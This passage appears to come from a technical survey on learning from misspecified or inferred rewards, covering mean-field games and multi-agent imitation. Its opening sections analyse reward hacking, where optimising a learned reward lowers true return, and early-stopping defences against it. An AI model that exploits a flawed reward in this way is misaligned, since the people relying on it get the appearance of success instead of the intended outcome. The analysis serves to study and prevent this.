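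Training on the learned reward resembles steepest ascent within the polytope. In the interior, each step follows the direction of the learned reward, so the true return also rises if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn and continue along that side, and the true return may fall in the new direction.

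The three-state example shows this with averages in place of discounted frequencies. Rewards there depend only on the state, so the share of time in each state is enough to describe a policy. The possible shares form a triangle, whose corners are always staying in the common state, always staying in the intermediate state, and always moving. Let the learner start by moving half the time in both states:

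| Point on the walk | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| First side of the triangle | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| End | 7.5 | −1 |

On the first stretch, the learner increases its visits to both the intermediate state and the goal. At the side of the triangle, it already moves whenever it is in the common state, so it cannot reach the intermediate state any more often. It can collect more learned reward only by staying in the intermediate state longer, which means fewer visits to the goal.

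The true return falls at a side only if the true reward points far enough away from the learned one. The risk grows as training continues, because each turn takes the walk further from the direction of the learned reward, and the learned return then rises more slowly. This fits the finding that more capable agents exploit wrong rewards more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly proves that an imperfect reward can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

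Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on rewards at various distances from the true one, using small random problems that included grids, trees and a walk beside a cliff. They increased the optimisation by making the policies less random. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The effect was stronger when the two rewards were further apart, and weaker for short-sighted agents.

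### Stopping early and what it costs

If a developer knows that the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most $\theta$, it is possible to stop before the true return can fall. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop when the next stretch of training would satisfy

$$\frac{\text{gain in learned return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{steepest possible slope}.$$

Distance here means the distance between the lists of frequencies, and the steepest possible slope is the slope inside the polytope, where no side restricts the direction of movement. Suppose the next stretch is at an angle $\phi$ to the learned reward. Some true reward within an angle $\theta$ of the learned one decreases along this stretch exactly when $\phi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when $\cos\phi < \sin\theta$. The value of $\cos\phi$ is the slope of the stretch divided by the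 steepest slope.

In the three-state example, the angle between the rewards is about 54 degrees, so the stopping threshold is the sine of that angle, 0.81. Along the side of the triangle, the learned return rises at 0.71 times its initial rate, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the learner at the side, with a true reward of 0.71 per step, close to the best possible 0.75. If the developer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the threshold would be 0.64, and the learner would continue to the end and earn −1.

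The penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues is just as sensitive in this example. If the base policy is to always move, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.69 under it. With the penalty weight set for that correlation, always moving scores 1.40 and staying in the intermediate state scores −0.09, so the learner keeps moving. If the developer instead assumes a correlation of 0.9, staying scores 2.96 and beats always moving.

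In the experiments, early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it often gave up a lot of true reward. The average loss was about 10% in random problems, 20% in trees, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% beside the cliff. Losses varied widely between runs; in the random problems, for example, at least half the runs lost almost nothing, while a few lost nearly everything. The losses occur because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even though most of the others would continue to rise. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

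Some developers already stop training early without calculating an angle. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested whether rewards corrected with human feedback could train new policies from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, that a learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it and fail for a new one. The repaired rewards mostly worked, but in the glucose task performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the repair used.

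The stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle, which cannot be determined from the learned reward alone. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning method and the amount of data, or by asking experts to judge some outcomes directly. If the estimate is too low, the final policy can be as bad as one trained without a stopping rule.

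## A large population in which every agent copies the expert

The results so far concern a single learner in an environment whose rules stay the same whatever the learner does. But a company that trains one driving policy may install it in thousands of cars, which then make up much of the traffic that each of them meets. An error that would delay a single car by a few seconds can block a road if every car makes it.

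### Mean-field games

A mean-field game models a very large population of identical agents, each of which responds to how the others are distributed across states. An agent's rewards and transition probabilities can depend on the share of the population in each state, but not on what any other individual agent does. Each agent is too small to change these shares alone. Tracking only the shares makes the model much easier to solve than a game that tracks every player, where the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of players.

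For example, suppose commuters can choose between two roads. The motorway takes $10 + 20x$ minutes when a share $x$ of the drivers use it, and the back road always takes 20 minutes. When half the drivers take the motorway, the split is a Nash equilibrium, because both roads take 20 minutes and nobody can save time by switching.

In general, let $\rho^\pi$ be the sequence of population distributions that results when everyone follows policy $\pi$, and let $V(\pi', \rho)$ be the return of one agent that follows $\pi'$ while the population moves according to $\rho$. The deviation regret of $\pi$, which the literature on these games calls exploitability, is the most that one agent could gain by departing from it:

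$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \rho^\pi) - V(\pi, \rho^\pi)$$

At an equilibrium the deviation regret is zero.

A social optimum is a shared policy that gives the highest return when everyone follows it. In the road example, the average journey takes $20 - 10x + 20x^2$ minutes, with a minimum of 18.75 when a quarter of drivers use the motorway. This split is not an equilibrium, because the motorway then takes only 15 minutes and drivers on the back road would want to switch. When drivers choose their own routes, they overuse the motorway because they ignore the delay they cause others.

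### How a shared error grows

In *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games*, Ramponi, Kolev and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a whole population adopts a policy learned from experts at equilibrium. Earlier work had mostly considered how well a single imitator would do among the experts.

At each step, the copier's error is the sum of the absolute differences between its action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. The copying error $\epsilon$ is the largest of these averages over all steps. An agent that wrongly departs from the expert's action once in 200 choices has an error of 0.01.

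Now let $d_n$ be the gap between the two populations after $n$ steps, which is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between the share of experts and the share of copiers there. It runs from 0 to 2. The next distribution of a population is

$$\rho_{n+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \rho_n(s)\,\pi_n(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,\rho_n),$$

and the copiers can differ from the experts in each of the three factors:

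- They may already be in different states. This contributes at most $d_n$.
- They may choose different actions, which contributes at most $\epsilon$.
- The same action may have different results because the surrounding population is different. This contributes at most $L d_n$, where $L$ measures how strongly the dynamics depend on the population.

Together these give

$$d_{n+1} \le (1 + L)\,d_n + \epsilon.$$

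Both populations start from the same distribution, so $d_n \le \epsilon\,\frac{(1+L)^n - 1}{L}$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 0.1$, the gap is at most 0.01 after one step, 0.021 after two and about 0.57 after twenty. The gaps over a run of 20 steps add up to at most about 3.7. If the dynamics do not depend on the population, so that $L = 0$, each step adds at most 0.01 to the gap, and the sum of the gaps over the run is at most 1.9.

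The bound grows like compound interest because the gap at each step, through its effect on the crowd, widens the gap at the next. It stops being informative when it reaches 2, since no gap can be larger. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this happens after 200 steps if $L = 0$, after 32 steps if $L = 0.1$ and after 12 steps if $L = 0.5$. Even a tenfold reduction in the copying error, to 0.001, only extends the useful range from 32 steps to 56 when $L = 0.1$.

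To get from the population gap to the deviation regret, Ramponi and colleagues compare the copiers' policy $\pi^A$ with any alternative $\pi'$. Writing $E$ for the expert, the possible gain $V(\pi',\rho^A) - V(\pi^A,\rho^A)$ is the sum of four differences:

$$\begin{aligned}
&[V(\pi',\rho^A) - V(\pi',\rho^E)] + [V(\pi',\rho^E) - V(\pi^E,\rho^E)] \\
&+ [V(\pi^E,\rho^E) - V(\pi^A,\rho^E)] + [V(\pi^A,\rho^E) - V(\pi^A,\rho^A)]
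\end{aligned}$$

The first and last are the effects of a changed population on a single agent, which the recursion limits. The second is never positive, because the experts are at equilibrium. The third is what one copier loses among experts. Over $H$ steps, this leads to

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A) \le \left(H^2 r_{\max} + 2(1+L)^H\,\frac{L_r + r_{\max}}{L^2}\right)\epsilon,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest size of the reward in the expert population and $L_r$ measures how strongly the reward depends on the population.

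If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and do not depend on the crowd, the bound for 20 steps with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 0.1$ is about 17.5, while the largest possible deviation regret is 40. A separate theorem gives a bound of 4 when $L = 0$. From 36 steps onwards, the bound for $L = 0.1$ exceeds the largest possible deviation regret. Nobody has proved a matching lower bound, so the true worst-case regret may be smaller.

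This theorem covers errors in the policy and the population shift they cause. It covers errors in an inferred reward only through the actions they lead to. A policy trained on an inferred reward satisfies the bound if its action probabilities are close to the expert's, but the theorem does not establish how accurate the reward must be to make them close.

### A state that pulls in the crowd

Ramponi and colleagues illustrate the feedback with a two-state game. All agents start in a good state with a reward of 0. The bad state has a reward of −1 per step, and no agent can leave it. In the good state, one action always leads to the bad state. The other leads there with a probability of $L$ times the share of agents already in the bad state, capped at 1, so it is safe while nobody is there.

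The experts always take the safe action, so none of them enters the bad state. Suppose copiers take the harmful action once in 200 choices, so that $\epsilon = 0.01$. With $L = 0$, about 9% of them are in the bad state after 19 steps. With $L = 0.5$, the share is 41% after 10 steps and 99% after 19. Over a run of 20 steps, the average copier loses 9.0 units of return when $L = 0.5$, compared with 0.9 when $L = 0$.

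Ramponi and colleagues calculated such losses for horizons of up to 100 steps and values of $L$ up to 2, and found that the loss for a given copying error rose with both. They treat the whole loss as deviation regret, which would be right if a careful agent among the copiers could keep a return of 0. But in this game the copiers' behaviour lowers a careful agent's return too. With $L = 0.5$, an agent that always took the safe action would gain only about 0.3 over the other copiers, compared with 0.9 with $L = 0$. The game therefore shows that feedback can greatly reduce a population's return, but not that it increases deviation regret, which can be low even when the population is doing very badly.

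### Matching the whole population

The size of the error in this game depends heavily on what is compared. The table gives the largest error over the 20 steps for $L = 0.5$ and the same copiers.

| What is compared with the experts | Error in the game | How the bound on deviation regret grows with $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| The copier's action probabilities in the states experts visit | 0.01 | Exponentially |
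| The states and actions of one copier among experts | 0.19 | Exponentially |
| The states and actions of a population of copiers | 1.99 | With the square of $H$ |

Earlier methods for mean-field games mostly try to control the error in the second row. They treat the experts' population as fixed, which turns the problem into ordinary imitation by one agent, but in practice they have to estimate that population from samples. Ramponi and colleagues call this reasoning circular, because the aim is to reproduce the experts' population.

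They propose using the error in the third row instead. If it is at most $\epsilon$ at every step, then

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A) \le \big((2L_r + r_{\max})H + 3L\,r_{\max}H^2\big)\,\epsilon.$$

In the example with 20 steps and $L = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.4 instead of 17.5. But an error of 0.01 is much harder to achieve by this measure, because the copying population has to end up in nearly the same places as the experts. The feedback still exists, but the measured error now includes its effect, so a developer can see it and train to reduce it.

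A learner could reduce this error by solving

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\,\big[V_f(\pi^E, \rho^E) - V_f(\pi, \rho^\pi)\big],$$

where $f$ is a reward between −1 and 1 for each state, action and time step. One program looks for a reward under which the experts do better than the copiers, and the other changes the copiers' policy to close the difference. As in GAIL, the reward is only a tool for matching behaviour. But in GAIL the second program solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Here it has to take into account that changing the policy moves the whole population, a problem known as mean-field control.

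Ramponi and colleagues leave the design of a practical algorithm to future work. Adversarial methods usually rely on swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum. This may not be possible when the dynamics depend on the population, because the set of distributions that policies can produce may not be convex.

None of this is necessary if the crowd affects only the rewards. The dynamics are then the same for experts and copiers, and the guarantees are similar to those for a single agent. With $L = 0$, the two errors in states and actions are also the same.

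### Shocks that hit everyone at once

In the model so far, the population follows a fixed path once everyone has chosen a policy. Real populations also face shared shocks, or "common noise", such as a storm that closes a road or news that moves a whole market. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extends the analysis to this case. The shocks make the population's distribution random, so a good policy has to respond to that distribution. For example, drivers who know that a closure has filled the back road can take the motorway.

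Their policies therefore depend on the population as well as on the agent's own state. This adds another kind of feedback, because a copier in the wrong crowd also reacts to the wrong crowd. If $L_E$ measures how strongly policies react, the recursion for the average gap becomes

$$d_{n+1} \le (1 + L + L_E)\,d_n + \epsilon.$$

With $L = L_E = 0.1$ and the same $\epsilon = 0.01$, the upper bound on the summed gap over 20 steps rises from 3.7 to about 8.3.

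Lambrecht and Laurière also show that a single copier among experts loses at most $H^2 r_{\max}\,\epsilon$, or 4 in the example, however strongly the dynamics depend on the population. A trial with one self-driving car among human drivers can therefore go well and reveal little about what happens when every car uses the same policy. Matching the states and actions of the whole population again replaces the exponential bound on deviation regret with one that grows with $H^2$. Like the earlier theorems, these results cover errors in the policy and the population but assume that the experts are at an exact equilibrium for the true reward.

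The experiments compared copiers that could see the population with copiers that could not. There were three simulated environments:

- In a game with two states, agents preferred the less crowded state, but a random force sometimes overrode their choices.
- On a beach with 20 positions, agents wanted to be near a bar unless more than 10% of the population was already there. Random events moved everyone at certain positions.
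- In a town with two nightclubs, agents wanted to be near a club and near one another, but lost interest in a club that was too full. Random shifts moved blocks of neighbouring agents.

Lambrecht and Laurière ran 25 combinations of settings five times each in every environment. The copiers that could see the population did better throughout, although their advantage in return was less clear in the nightclub environment. The copiers that could not see it had learned an average of the experts' reactions. If experts go to the bar when it is quiet and avoid it when it is full, a copier that cannot tell how full it is does something in between either way.

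Ignoring the population removes $L_E$ from the recursion, but a copier that does this cannot match experts who react to the population, so its $\epsilon$ stays large however much data it has. All the evidence comes from simulations, and Lambrecht and Laurière leave real-world data to future work. In the two larger environments, the "experts" were neural networks trained to approximate an equilibrium.

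### When the reward itself is wrong

An error in the reward can have a small or a very large effect, depending on how the agents plan. Suppose an inferred reward makes the back road seem one minute worse than it is. Both roads take 20 minutes in the experts' traffic, so cars that plan for that traffic all take the motorway, and their journeys last 30 minutes. If the cars plan for the traffic they create themselves, they settle where $10 + 20x = 21$, with 55% on the motorway. A car on the motorway could then save only one minute by switching.

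The second case generalises to any inferred reward that is within $\delta$ of the true one for every state, action and population, provided the agents reach an equilibrium for the inferred reward. Replacing the inferred reward with the true one, while holding the population fixed at that equilibrium, changes any policy's return over $H$ steps by at most $H\delta$. Deviation regret is the difference between two such returns, so it is at most $2H\delta$. The bound has no exponential term because both returns are computed in the same population.

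This simple bound does cover errors in the reward, but its condition is hard to meet. Observing experts at one equilibrium only shows how people behave in one sequence of crowds. If half the drivers always take the motorway, we cannot tell from the data how much they would mind if it were twice as full. The inferred reward for other crowds is so far a guess, and copying errors can lead the population into those crowds. Ramponi and colleagues point out that methods that keep the population fixed at the experts' distribution do not even need a reward that depends on the crowd. A game can also have several equilibria, so agents with a nearly correct reward may settle in a worse one than the experts did.

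### One reward for the whole population

In 2018, Yang and colleagues proposed applying ordinary IRL to mean-field games by treating the whole population as one agent. This agent's state is the distribution of the population, its action is the policy that everyone follows, and its reward is the population's average reward.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that this method assumes full cooperation. An optimal policy for the combined agent maximises the average reward, so it is a social optimum. If the experts are instead at an equilibrium where each pursues their own interest, the method has to find a reward, different from the experts' own, that makes their behaviour socially optimal.

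The two roads show the size of the bias. An observer knows the travel times, sees half the drivers on the motorway, and assumes they are minimising the average journey time. At that split, one more driver on the motorway would spend 20 minutes there and add a total of 10 minutes to other drivers' journeys. The observer therefore infers that drivers dislike the back road as much as 10 extra minutes of driving, although they do not dislike it.

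If a central planner uses this reward on the same roads, the two errors cancel and half the cars take the motorway, as before. If each car uses it to choose its own route, the back road seems to take 30 minutes, so every car takes the motorway, which then does take 30 minutes. The planner also goes wrong if conditions change. When roadworks add five minutes to the motorway, 25% of real drivers take it, but the planner sends 37.5% of cars that way.

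A social optimum need not be an equilibrium, as Ramponi and colleagues note. In the road example, the only equilibrium is not socially optimal. Chen and colleagues describe a social optimum as a special kind of equilibrium, but this mistake does not affect the argument about bias.

Their own method, Mean Field IRL (MFIRL), infers the reward of an individual. It estimates the experts' population $\rho^E$ by counting how often they visit each state, and then looks for a reward that makes the experts' policy a best response to that population:

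$$\max_{r}\,\Big[V_r(\pi^E, \rho^E) - \max_{\pi} V_r(\pi, \rho^E)\Big]$$

The expression is never positive, and it is zero when no agent could do better than the experts. Chen and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the true reward is one of the solutions. The theorem does not guarantee that the method finds the true reward, because the all-zero reward is again a solution.

They tested both approaches on five small games with 100 agents and 50 steps. In one, firms decide whether to invest in product quality. Each level of quality earns a firm 0.03 per step, but each level of average quality lowers every firm's profit by 0.2. Investing can therefore be profitable for one firm but bad for firms as a group, so someone who assumes that firms maximise their average profit must misjudge what they gain from quality.

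In the three games where the experts were at a competitive equilibrium, MFIRL came close to the experts and the population-level method did not. When the experts cooperated, both methods did well, but MFIRL needed fewer demonstrations because each play of the game gives it 100 individual records, compared with only one record for the population-level method.

Chen and colleagues then changed the transition probabilities. The table compares policies computed from the learned rewards with policies computed from the true reward. The policy difference is a sum of KL divergences. Lower values are better in every column.

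| Game | Experts | Policy difference, MFIRL | Policy difference, population-level | Lost return, MFIRL | Lost return, population-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Competitive | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Malware | Competitive | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Competitive | 7.09 | 7.55 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Virus | Cooperative | 1.54 | 1.89 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Left-right | Cooperative | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

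In the investment and malware games, the population-level reward led to policies more than three times as far from the correct one as the other method's policies. Return fell only modestly, by about 6% of its size in the malware game and by less in the other two competitive games. In the investment game, the difference in return between the methods was smaller than the variation between runs of the population-level method.

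These figures may understate the harm, because they measure how well a central planner would do with the learned reward. Chen and colleagues computed the social optimum for every reward, since it is more likely to be unique than an equilibrium. In the road example, the planner made a much smaller error than cars that each acted on the same reward for themselves.

The last test was a simulated battle between two groups of 64 agents, in which attacking was less risky when friends were nearby. MFIRL again came closer to the experts' performance when each agent had its own reward. The population-level method deviated widely from it.

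### What the newer methods assume

*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) allows more complicated rewards than most earlier methods, which used a weighted sum of a few chosen features. The reward can be any function from a large class defined by a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between situations. In a test on a traffic game in which drivers' preferences reverse depending on where they are, the method's error in recovering the drivers' policy was less than a tenth of the error of a linear reward with a similar number of parameters.

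Like other MCE methods, this one matches the experts' feature totals, but it also requires the policy to keep the population in the experts' distribution. Anahtarci and colleagues proved that any policy that meets both conditions is an equilibrium under the true reward. By Abbeel and Ng's argument, a policy that matches the totals does as well in the experts' population as the experts' own policy. The second condition ensures that the population can stay in the experts' distribution when every agent uses the copied policy.

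The theorem guarantees the policy, not the inferred reward, and it requires both matches to be exact. It also rests on several assumptions:

- The experts are at an equilibrium in which the distribution of the population does not change over time.
- The true reward belongs to the chosen class.
- The learner knows the experts' distribution and their feature totals exactly.

The algorithm also uses the transition probabilities for the experts' population. In practice, the distribution and the totals have to be estimated from a finite number of demonstrations. Anahtarci and colleagues argue that small estimation errors change the objective only gradually, but they leave a formal analysis to future work. That analysis would have to account for the feedback described above, because copiers who match the experts only approximately will start to shift the population.

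They also consider distributions that change over time, as traffic does during a rush hour. Their original algorithm fails in this case because it matches the totals over the whole period but not at each moment. A population could have the right number of cars on the motorway over a morning and still have too many at eight o'clock, so they developed a second algorithm that matches every time step separately.

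*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* covers agents that seek to maximise their average reward over an infinite time horizon. It also assumes a stationary equilibrium and exact knowledge of the experts' distribution and feature averages. Because it does not discount future rewards, it must also assume that an agent's long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting state, whatever policy the agent follows and whatever the population does. This excludes the game with the inescapable bad state, where an early mistake has permanent effects. In numerical examples on malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the experts'.

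## Agents with their own interests who may depart from the copied plan

In a mean-field game, one agent cannot change what the rest of the population does, but in a small group the others notice its actions and respond. Whether an agent in a small group gains by departing from a plan therefore depends on how the others would react, and recordings in which everyone follows the plan do not show those reactions.

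### A coordinator that learns from another coordinator

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a coordinator that recommends an action to each of several agents, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. Each agent sees only its own recommendation. The coordinator has no information about what the agents want and learns from recordings of an expert coordinator, such as an earlier version of the app.

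A coordinator's plan $\sigma$ gives the probability of each combination of recommendations in each state. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be the return of agent $i$ when everyone obeys, and let $\sigma_E$ be the expert's plan. The value gap is the most that any agent loses under the learned plan if everyone still obeys:

$$\max_i \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

Drivers can ignore an app, however. Let $\phi$ be a rule by which agent $i$ departs from its recommendations, and let $J_i(\sigma,\phi)$ be its return when it does so and the others obey. The deviation regret of a plan is

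$$\mathcal{R}(\sigma) = \max_i \max_\phi \big[J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

The regret of a plan $\sigma$, written $\mathcal{R}(\sigma)$, is the most any agent could gain by departing from the coordinator's recommendations. If it is zero, no agent can gain by ignoring the coordinator, and the plan is a correlated equilibrium. The regret gap, $\mathcal{R}(\sigma) - \mathcal{R}(\sigma_E)$, is the regret of the copied plan minus that of the expert's plan $\sigma_E$.

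With one agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal, because the agent's best departure from any plan is the optimal policy, which has the same return whichever plan it replaces. The two gaps can differ widely when there are several agents.

### A state missing from the recordings

Suppose a driver earns 5 by following either the expert's plan or the learner's copy of it. If the driver turned into a side street instead, the expert would send other traffic through that street, and the driver would earn only 2. But nobody in the recordings ever turned there, so the learner has to guess what to recommend to the other drivers. Its guess happens to keep the street clear, so the driver earns 9 by turning.

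The value gap is zero because the plans have the same results when everyone obeys. The driver would lose 3 by turning off under the expert's plan but gain 4 by doing so under the learner's. The regret gap is therefore 4 if no other departure brings a gain.

Tang and colleagues split the gain from a departure into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma) = {}& [J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)] + [J_i(\sigma_E,\phi) - J_i(\sigma_E)] \\
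&+ [J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)]
\end{aligned}$$

For the driver, this is $(9-2) + (2-5) + (5-5) = 4$. Copying the expert well makes the last bracket small, and the middle bracket depends only on the expert. The first bracket compares the two plans in the states that a departing agent would reach, where the learner may have no data.

Tang and colleagues proved that this part can grow with the length of the task. In their example, two agents share the same reward and earn nothing under either plan. If agent 1 departs at the start, this leads to a state the expert never visited. There, the expert's recommendation to agent 2 would leave agent 1 with nothing, but the learner's recommendation lets agent 1 earn 1 in every remaining step. Over $H$ steps, agent 1 gains $H-2$ by departing, even though the learner matches the expert's recorded states and actions exactly. The departure would benefit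 both agents because they share the reward. Deviation regret can therefore be large even when a departure does no harm, since it measures only the incentive to depart.

A zero regret gap does not guarantee a zero value gap either, because a game can have several equilibria and the learner may reach a worse one. The guarantee holds only if the regret gap is zero for every reward function and the agents can depart in any way. To prove this, Tang and colleagues consider a reward of −1 for one combination of state and actions and 0 for everything else. An agent can always avoid the penalty by departing from the plan, so the deviation regret equals the expected number of times the combination occurs. If the regrets are equal for every such reward, the two plans must produce the same behaviour.

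### Finding out what the expert would have done

Copying the expert's recommendations and running IRL on the whole group as if it were one agent both keep the value gap small. Neither method limits the regret gap unless the expert spends at least a share $c$ of the time in every state. The bound for both methods is then proportional to $\epsilon u H / c$, where $\epsilon$ is the error in matching the expert and $u$ is the most that one joint action can change an agent's return if the coordinator follows the expert's plan afterwards. Tang and colleagues proved that this rate is the best possible for these methods.

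With a single agent, IRL has an advantage over copying because the learner practises in the environment and can correct its drift. It has no such advantage when agents may depart from the plan, because the learner can find out through practice where a departing agent ends up, but not what the expert would recommend there.

Tang and colleagues propose two methods that take departures into account. MALICE uses recordings that cover every state. In each round, it simulates every possible departure from the current plan and compares how often each state occurs after the departure with how often it occurs in the recordings. If a state takes up 1% of the expert's time but 50% of the time after some departure, an error there counts 50 times as much. MALICE then adjusts the plan to reduce the largest weighted error. This removes the division by $c$ from the bound, but $\epsilon$ is now the weighted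 error, which is harder to reduce when some states are rare.

BLADES needs an expert it can query, but the recordings don't have to cover every state. It tries out the departures, queries the expert about what to recommend in the states they lead to, and trains on the answers. The learner would then find out how the expert handles the side street. Querying is easy if the expert is an older program and laborious if the expert is a person. The bound is again proportional to $\epsilon u H$.

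Both methods are idealised, and Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work. One obstacle is the number of ways an agent can depart from the copied plan. An agent with three actions in each of 20 states has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, fixed policies it could switch to.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives two methods for choosing which departures to examine. The first, MAIL-BRO, uses a program that computes the most profitable departure from the current policies, and queries the expert only in states that this departure leads to. The program needs the agents' rewards, which an imitation learner usually does not know. The second, MURMAIL, instead looks for departures that lead to states where the learner and the expert behave most differently. The running time of both methods grows polynomially with the size of the game, but they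 may need many queries. Halving the allowed deviation regret multiplies the bound on the number of queries by 16 for MAIL-BRO and by 256 for MURMAIL.

In general, a learner needs some access to the expert beyond recordings. Freihaut and colleagues proved that for any method that uses only recordings, there is a two-player game in which it fails, even with unlimited recordings and exact knowledge of the transition probabilities. In the game of Tang and colleagues, a learner with this knowledge could steer the agents back to states that the expert had visited. In Freihaut and colleagues' game, each pair of actions in the critical state leads to a different state, so knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help the learner infer what the expert would do there. In simulations of this game, copying failed when the recordings missed the critical state, while MURMAIL reduced the deviation regret.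 When the recordings covered that state, copying could need less data than MURMAIL.

### When copying is enough

Copying is safe if each expert plays a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. No reaction by the others can then make a departure more profitable than the expert's own policy. For $n$ agents with rewards between −1 and 1, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, proved that the deviation regret is at most

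$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With three agents, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a copying error of 0.01, this is 6 out of a possible 20. Dominant strategies are uncommon, though. For example, a driver's best route usually depends on which routes other drivers take.

For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term $\delta(\epsilon)$ to $2n\epsilon$. This term is an upper limit on how far an agent's best policy can move when the others' policies change by $\epsilon$. In some games, an arbitrarily small change can reverse the best policy, which makes the bound useless. They suggest that an entropy bonus can help because it makes each agent's best policy change more gradually.

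They also show that matching only the states is not enough, even when the expert visits all of them. In their example, two copiers visit three states exactly as often as the experts do but take different actions. Each copier earns −1 per step, while each expert earns 2/3. This is a problem for anyone who learns from position data without actions.

### Rewards that explain an equilibrium

If the learner knew what every driver wanted, it could calculate an equilibrium for the side street without asking the expert. However, *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows that one observed equilibrium gives very little information about the agents' rewards, so inferring them may not make up for the missing data.

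They call a set of rewards, one for each agent, feasible if the observed policies are an equilibrium under it. When the agents do not randomise, the feasible rewards of agent $i$ have the form

$$R_i(s,a) = V_i(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_i(s') - A_i(s,a),$$

where $a$ lists the actions of all the agents and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The function $V_i$ can be anything, and its two terms are the familiar potential shaping. $A_i(s,a)$ is the amount that agent $i$ loses if the agents take the joint action $a$ once and then return to the equilibrium. It is zero if everyone follows the equilibrium, and it cannot be negative if $i$ alone departs. If anyone else departs, it can be any number, because an equilibrium only rules out gains from departing alone. (The formula in a February 2025 version of the paper sets $A_i$ to zero in this last case, which is too narrow and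 conflicts with the paper's own example.)

Three agents with four actions each have 64 joint actions in every state. An observed equilibrium restricts $A_i$ for only four of them.

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. The table gives the rewards of hunter 1 and hunter 2 in a true game and in two other games. An observer sees them hunt stag together every time.

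| Choices | True game | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 1 hunts stag, 2 hunts hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| 1 hunts hare, 2 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

All three games explain what the observer sees. Hunting hare together is also an equilibrium in the true game, but not in game A, where stag is always the better choice. Game B has new equilibria in which one hunter goes for stag and the other for hare. If learners train on game B and settle on one of these, both earn 0 in the true game instead of 3. The one hunting hare could gain 3 by switching to stag, so the deviation regret is 3, even though the inferred rewards fit the data perfectly.

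Even learners who know the true rewards might settle on the worse equilibrium, where both hunt hare and earn 1 each.

Seeing more than one equilibrium would help. The observer could rule out games A and B if they also met a pair of hunters who always hunt hare. Freihaut and Ramponi propose that feasible rewards should explain all the equilibria of the true game, but they acknowledge that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

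### How estimation errors carry over to the rewards

In practice, the learner has to estimate both the equilibrium and the transition probabilities from samples. Freihaut and Ramponi proved that for every reward $R_i$ that explains the true equilibrium, some reward $\hat R_i$ explains the estimated one and satisfies

$$|R_i(s,a) - \hat R_i(s,a)| \le A_i(s,a)\,|1_E - 1_{\hat E}| + \gamma \sum_{s'} |V_i(s')|\,|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)|.$$

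Here $1_E$ is 1 if agent $i$ alone departs from the equilibrium in the joint action $a$, and 0 otherwise. $1_{\hat E}$ is defined the same way for the estimated equilibrium. The first term therefore matters only where the learner is wrong about which actions belong to the equilibrium. The second comes from errors in the transition probabilities. If the learner wrongly shifts 2% of the probability from one state to another, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no value exceeding 10 in size, the second term is at most $0.9 \times 10 \times 0.04 = 0.36$.

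As in a mean-field game, when agents reach an equilibrium for nearly correct rewards, their deviation regret is limited. If the transition probabilities are known and the rewards are within $\delta$ of the true ones everywhere, this regret is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

But the theorem guarantees only that the candidates include a reward close to the true one, not that the method will choose it. An observer with perfect data on the stag hunt has an error bound of zero and can still pick game B.

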